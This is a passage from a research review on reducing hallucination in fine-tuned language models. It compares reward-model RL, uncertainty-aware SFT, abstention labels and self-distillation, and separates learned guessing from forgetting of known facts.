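The most important caveat is that the two reward models differ in their training text as well as their caution. During RL, a reward model scores text by a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. The conservative model was trained on this kind of text, while the standard one was trained on GPT-3.5's writing, which probably differs in length, phrasing and typical mistakes. A reward model usually works better on text that resembles its training data, and this alone could explain part of the gap between 0.53 and 0.64. A cleaner test would train both on Llama's responses and change only how many of the unfamiliar claims were true. The short-answer experiment did vary the labels in this way, but it was not followed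 by RL.

FActScore also supplied the training labels and then scored the results. If it tends to label vague claims as true, RL will favor vague claims and the final score will count them as improvements. This mainly affects the comparison with SFT, since both reward models were trained on FActScore labels. The final score could still favor the conservative reward model if that model predicted FActScore's labels, including any systematic errors, more accurately on Llama's text.

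Finally, these "long-form" answers are short. The SFT targets are single sentences, so a response has room for only a few facts, and leaving out a doubtful one does little harm. In an answer of several paragraphs, a cautious model could leave out much more information.

### Cutting unknown claims from the training answers

A year later, *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduced UNIT, a method that automates the custom targets the lab had avoided. UNIT splits each target answer into claims and estimates how unsure the base model is of each. It considers the other words the model might have written at each point and measures how much of their probability goes to words that would contradict the claim. One version, UNITcut, removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset and has a language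 model rewrite the rest into fluent answers.

In the best case, Llama 3.1 8B trained on human-written long answers, removing unfamiliar material from the training answers raised the share of true claims in biographies from 49% to 70%. An informativeness score based on pairwise comparisons fell from 16.8 to 10.6. For Qwen2.5 14B, the share of true claims rose by 4 to 14 points, and informativeness rose in some runs and fell in others. These runs used full fine-tuning, so the benefit does not depend on LoRA. But the cut answers are also shorter, which may explain some of the gain. Removing the same number of claims at random would show how much. The lab ran a similar control for trivia by placing "I don't know" labels at random.

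The other version, UNITref, keeps the full answer and adds a list of the claims for which the model's uncertainty is high. The lists were little help in spotting false claims in biographies. Their balanced accuracy was between 49% and 55%, while random flagging would get 50%. Even with the best possible cutoff on the uncertainty measure, balanced accuracy rarely exceeded 65%, partly because models sometimes have low uncertainty about false claims.

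### Later RL on longer answers

Faster fact-checking has made it possible to do without a reward model. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sped up VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that searches the web. They cut the time to check a response from two minutes to under five seconds, so they could score every response during RL. Their main model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 25.9% to 47.1% and stated more supported facts.

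Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, stayed closer to the Berkeley recipe. They sampled eight responses per question from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and trained a reward model on the supported and refuted ones. They also turned the supported claims into a checklist of facts that a good answer should include. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, used checklists too, but had other language models write them. All three groups compared a reward for truth alone with a mixed reward:

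| Study and model | Reward | Truth, before and after | Detail or usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Truth only | 45.0% → 69.7% of claims supported | Judge preferred it to the original 43.5% of the time |
| | Truth and relevance | 45.0% → 68.1% | 54.4% of the time |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | Truth only | FActScore 46.8% → 69.6% | Recall of relevant facts 0.661 → 0.369 |
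| | Truth and checklist | 46.8% → 61.2% | 0.661 → 0.681 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Truth only | 21.4% → 41.2% of answers free of unsupported claims | Checklist coverage 0.459 → 0.334 |
| | Truth, checklist and relevance | 21.4% → 27.3% | 0.459 → 0.499 |

Rewarding truth alone made answers worse in every case, though not always shorter. Chen's model stated more supported facts but drifted off the subject. In an early run, it answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

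The lab's model did not lose true facts, and the scoring is probably part of the reason. Li's truth reward is an average over claims, and Wang's is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise. One safe statement can earn full marks under either. The lab's reward is a sum, so each further true fact adds 2 points. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a reward of the same form,

$$r = \sum_{k} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

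where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if not, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, a correct claim earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6, which is the lab's +2 and −3 divided by five.

Li's results are the best later evidence for training a reward model on the base model's own claims. Using FActScore itself as the reward raised the FActScore result only to 54.8%, compared with 69.6% from the truth reward model alone. But Li's main comparisons do not include a reward model trained on another model's claims, so the lab's confound remains. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) extended the shared-knowledge idea by using small classifiers to compute the reward from the base model's internal activations. They report 58% fewer hallucinations for Gemma 3 12B, but only 10 of those points come from the trained model itself. The rest come from a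 monitor that flags doubtful claims as the model writes and has it correct them.

It is less clear how well RL gains hold up outside the original papers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives a reward of 1 only if a check finds no error anywhere in the response. On long answers, this reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of false claims by 39.3% while keeping nearly as many correct ones. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried the same reward on the same model in *Only Say What You Know*, and a score that combines the share and number of supported claims rose only from 65.6 to 65.8. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 61.5 to 68.1. Their own method, a form of SFT, scored higher on both models, reaching 69.1 and 71.8. It labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable and trains on answers rewritten to use only the reliable steps.

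*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five factuality methods, including Chen's, on Llama 3.1 8B. None was significantly better than the untrained model on the common benchmark, apart from one small gain and one artifact of very short answers. This is weak evidence against Chen's method, because it received only a tenth of its original training and was trained with LoRA, and because Luo's group got gains on Llama from a similar reward.

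Their findings about measurement are more relevant to the Berkeley results. When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points for the methods that write long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Many claims that an automatic checker counts as false may therefore be true, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn to penalize them.

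## Later experiments on new facts: learned guessing or forgetting

The Berkeley experiments concern questions that the base model already got wrong. Fine-tuning can also cause factual forgetting, where the model gets questions wrong that the base model got right. Suppose a base model reliably places Milan in Italy but has never stored where Bridget Driscoll lived. If the fine-tuned model puts Driscoll in Leeds, it has guessed, whereas if it puts Milan in Greece, it has forgotten. Training it to respond "I don't know" would be a poor remedy for forgetting because the base model had the right answer.

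Many tests mix learned guessing with forgetting because they report one accuracy figure for all questions. Separating them requires sorting the test questions by what the base model could answer before fine-tuning. Sorting doesn't establish the cause of an error, because a habit of guessing learned from unfamiliar training examples could spread to questions the model knows and cause forgetting as well. Much of the later work examines whether this happens.

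### Answers that ignore the name

In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) propose a mechanism that resembles the blind guess. A model asked for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor, can either use what it has stored about him or ignore the name and answer "actor" because that is a common answer to questions about occupations. They argue that fine-tuning on well-stored facts strengthens the model's tendency to use the name, while fine-tuning on poorly stored facts strengthens the shortcut.

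They prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer, a much simplified language model. Its attention weights determine how much each part of the question contributes to the answer. Let $s_{\text{rel}}$ measure how strongly the information stored under the name favors the right answer, and $p_{\text{rel}}$ how strongly the wording of the question does. Each training step changes the attention in proportion to

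$$s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$$

If this is negative, attention moves from the name to the question's wording. Every question of the same type shares that wording, so the shift affects all other names too. The model still contains the facts, but they influence its answers less.

To test this on real models, Ghosal and colleagues took questions whose answers were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor" and split them by the popularity of the subject. The two halves had the same answers, so a difference in labels could not explain the results. On questions with other answers, accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. Llama 7B also attended less to names after training on obscure subjects. On ordinary benchmarks, training on lesser-known facts typically lowered accuracy by 5–10%.

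This is mainly evidence about forgetting. In the group's simulations, every fact had appeared in pretraining. The experiments on real models used popularity as a proxy for knowledge, so the test sets probably included some facts the models had never stored. The result still supports the Berkeley account, because a blind guess that ignores only the name in the question would still be a painter when the model is asked for one.

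### Evidence about questions the model never knew

The blind-guess hypothesis requires a model to have an internal signal of what it knows. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) tested whether SFT destroys that signal. After SFT on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, a model was much less honest about the limits of its knowledge. Yet simple classifiers could still identify, from its internal activity at every layer, which questions it knew enough to answer. A few more training steps restored much of the honesty. SFT had apparently left the signal in place but weakened its effect on the model's responses.

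In 2025, interpretability researchers found such a signal in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model trained to abstain. They traced its "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and "known answer" features suppress it when the question involves familiar people or topics. Michael Jordan's name triggers this suppression, but the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't, so the model apologizes when asked which sport Batkin plays. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features themselves, the model named a seemingly random sport. When given a sentence about Batkin's sport to complete outside the chat format, it wrote "pickleball".

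The signal can also misfire. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write, apparently because it had learned his name but not which papers he wrote. The circuit explains only part of the behavior, since the interventions had to be strong and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Still, the behavior fits the Berkeley view that training determines what a model does when it lacks an answer.

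*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the training data by limiting SFT answers to what the base model knew. Its most effective method, Recall Rewrite, keeps a claim only if the base model can recall it consistently. With Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, the method reduced false claims in biographies and improved refusals on UnknownBench, which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer. The refusal results are clearer evidence about questions whose answers the model never knew, because a false claim in a biography could also result from forgetting a fact.

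In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed both kinds of error in small models trained from scratch on invented biographies. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was, which let them make well-calibrated guesses without knowing anything about the individual. Once they began to learn facts about individuals, they became overconfident about people they had never seen. Fine-tuning on new people then quickly corrupted the facts the models had stored.

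### Errors on facts the model knew

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, measured this damage in a full-size model, Google's PaLM 2-S. They sampled 170 answers to each question from the base model, using ten sets of worked examples, and classified a question as unknown only if every answer was wrong, which was stricter than the Berkeley lab's cutoff for trivia. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown questions, for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data).

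The model learned the unknown answers slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. With longer training, accuracy fell as the model memorized more of them, and a straight line fitted the relationship well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

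Here $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half of the training examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about four points.

The average doesn't show how much the model forgot. In a run that trained only on unknown examples, accuracy on the best-known test questions fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 epochs. On unknown test questions, it rose from 0.6% to 3.2%. The model wasn't trained to abstain, so it got nearly all the unknown questions wrong at both points. The fall in accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from forgetting, and the test can't show whether SFT also made the model more willing to guess.

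Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless interpreted the result as learned guessing. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from training. For example, memorizing unknown locations could lower accuracy on who founded a company. A general habit of inventing answers would explain this, but so would damage to storage that different facts share.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled the model's knowledge more tightly. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the birth year, death year, university and major of 2,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half, so they had taught it every fact in the test. When they replaced all the training questions of one type, such as those about majors, with the same type of question about people new to the model, accuracy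 on that type fell by more than half. It fell much less when they kept some questions about majors the model had already learned. A small number of new facts that made up all the training questions of one type could do more harm than a larger number mixed with known facts.

Attention to the person's name fell along with accuracy, as Ghosal's theory predicts. Penalizing changes in attention reduced errors on the affected type, which suggests that the shift in attention helps cause them. The errors spread mainly through shared wording. In the reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

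Their remedy, KnownPatch, puts a few known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same examples shuffled together. Accuracy recovered even on types of fact missing from the patch. If training on facts about other people can restore an answer, the earlier training had not erased it. Some forgetting therefore looks like a tendency to ignore names, which is close to learned guessing.

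### Invented cities and random identifiers

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reached a different conclusion from Gekhman's earlier paper. They study only forgetting. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts that the base model had consistently answered correctly. Accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model memorized the unknown facts. It stayed high when they trained on known facts alone. They compared three explanations:

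- **Learned guessing:** SFT teaches the model to answer without regard to its knowledge. Any unknown facts should do similar damage.
- **Limited capacity:** New facts displace old ones as the model runs out of room. The damage should depend on how many facts the model learns.
- **Interference:** Learning a new fact disturbs the stored facts that have similar internal representations. The damage should be greatest when new and old names resemble each other.

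To separate these two explanations, they trained models to assign countries to invented places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models memorized all the new facts in both cases. Training on a million facts with city-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while training on identifiers lowered it by 0–4 points at every scale.

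They then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar the base model's representations of these names were to its representations of real cities, and trained on 10,000 facts of each type:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
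| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their theory treats the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject, $k$, to a direction for each answer, $u$. Learning that new subject $j$ has answer $a_j$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

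where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan because the two names have similar representations. After enough such changes, "Greece" can overtake "Italy".

The theory predicts the right order within the table but fits less well across different numbers of facts. It predicts that forgetting rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. If the similarities in the table are used as the overlap, this product is at least 20 times larger for a million identifiers than for 10,000 city-like names, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. The similarity figures probably include something that all names share and that causes little forgetting.

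Self-distillation reduced the loss in the main experiment from about 15 points to 2. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained the model on known and unknown facts with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term rewards the correct answer. The second penalizes differences between the model's word probabilities and the teacher's on the same text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn that an unfamiliar town is in Greece, but the penalty discourages changes to its other predictions. Penalties on changes to the weights themselves worked much less well. LoRA, which the Berkeley group used, also helped only a little. Its best accuracy on known facts was 83.4%, compared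 with 78.0% for full fine-tuning.

As a more realistic check, they fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary SFT and 1.7 points with self-distillation. But ordinary SFT ended only 2.6 points below the base model, and the test had only 229 questions, so the damage from this kind of data appears modest.

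The results with random identifiers are strong evidence against the simplest guessing account, in which any unknown fact teaches a model to make things up everywhere. They are also evidence against a simple capacity limit. A more selective habit of guessing is harder to rule out. If a model learned to guess about names like Bergadena, the habit might spread to real cities to the extent that they resemble those names, which would produce the same ordering as in the table. The internal measurements support interference, though. Representations of known places shifted about twice as far after training on city-like names as after training on identifiers, and self-distillation prevented the extra shift.

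These experiments do not test the Berkeley claim about questions a model cannot answer, because the base model could answer all of Kaplan's held-out questions. A model might retain the facts it already knew, such as those about Milan, and still make up ones it never knew, such as Driscoll's home town.

### Before and after memorization

Much of the apparent conflict may arise because the groups measured their models at different points in training. Early in training, a model can rely on blind guesses for the unknown examples. Memorization comes later and can disturb stored facts. Gekhman's results fit this sequence. At the accuracy peak, the model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the best-known questions correctly. It scored 52.9% on questions that the base model got right only with some prompts, while a model trained on questions of that kind scored 69.9%. Early training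 therefore mostly damaged weakly stored facts, and accuracy on the best-known ones collapsed with memorization.

Dang's main runs lasted only three epochs, which was probably too short to memorize most of the new facts, and the model had only recently learned the facts used for testing. A habit of ignoring names plausibly caused the early damage in these runs, while interference better explains the late damage in Kaplan's runs. Assigning different causes to the early and late damage relies on comparing different models and datasets. A stronger test would track both kinds of question through a single run and let the model abstain.

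The Berkeley group has also studied the timing of memorization, but in mathematics. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on worked solutions to math problems. A problem has one answer but many possible solutions, so a model that reaches the answer by another route has not merely copied the training text. Kang and colleagues therefore counted accuracy on a training problem only while the model had not memorized its solution:

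$$\text{MaskedAcc} = \text{Acc} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{Perp} > p]$$

Perplexity, $\text{Perp}$, measures how improbable the target solution is under the model. When it is at or below the threshold $p$, the solution counts as memorized and the masked accuracy is zero. The highest masked accuracy reached during training, capped at the model's current accuracy, is called the "pre-memorization accuracy". Its average over the training set closely predicted accuracy on new problems, with $R^2$ between 0.88 and 0.97. The group chose $p$ to give the best prediction, but a value chosen from one to three runs also worked for other runs.

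Memorization did less harm here than in the factual experiments. Models often learned to reproduce the whole training set and still solved new problems well, probably because a method for one problem can help with another, whereas knowing where one obscure town is doesn't help locate another. The advice on data therefore differs. Collecting more problems similar to those with low pre-memorization accuracy made training 1.5 to 2 times as data-efficient, while Gekhman's results suggest leaving out unknown facts. The math study did not measure hallucination, so it supports paying attention to timing but doesn't favor either explanation of false answers.

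### Choosing a remedy

If the main concern is forgetting, a developer can filter out unknown facts, freeze part of the model or use self-distillation. Kaplan's results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B show what each one costs:

| Training | Accuracy on known facts (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Known facts only | 95.8 | None in the data |
| Attention layers only, the rest frozen | 93.1 | 1.0 |
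| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Freezing is less reliable than it appears in the table. In the 7–8B models, training all of the attention weights still caused forgetting, and freezing prevented it only when a single part of the attention block was left trainable. Filtering can also remove too much. Gekhman's group got better overall accuracy by training on partly known facts than by training only on the best-known ones.

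Unlike these three methods, relabeling teaches a model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which the model didn't know half the answers, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". At the accuracy peak, this reduced wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36%. After 50 epochs, the relabeled model was still right on 62% of the questions it attempted, although it attempted slightly fewer than at the peak.

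A developer who wants to add some facts and have the model answer "I don't know" about others could combine relabeling and self-distillation. Kaplan's teacher model had trained only on questions with answers, so staying close to it would not encourage abstaining. A teacher first trained on "I don't know" examples might preserve abstention while the model learned new facts, but Kaplan's group did not try this.
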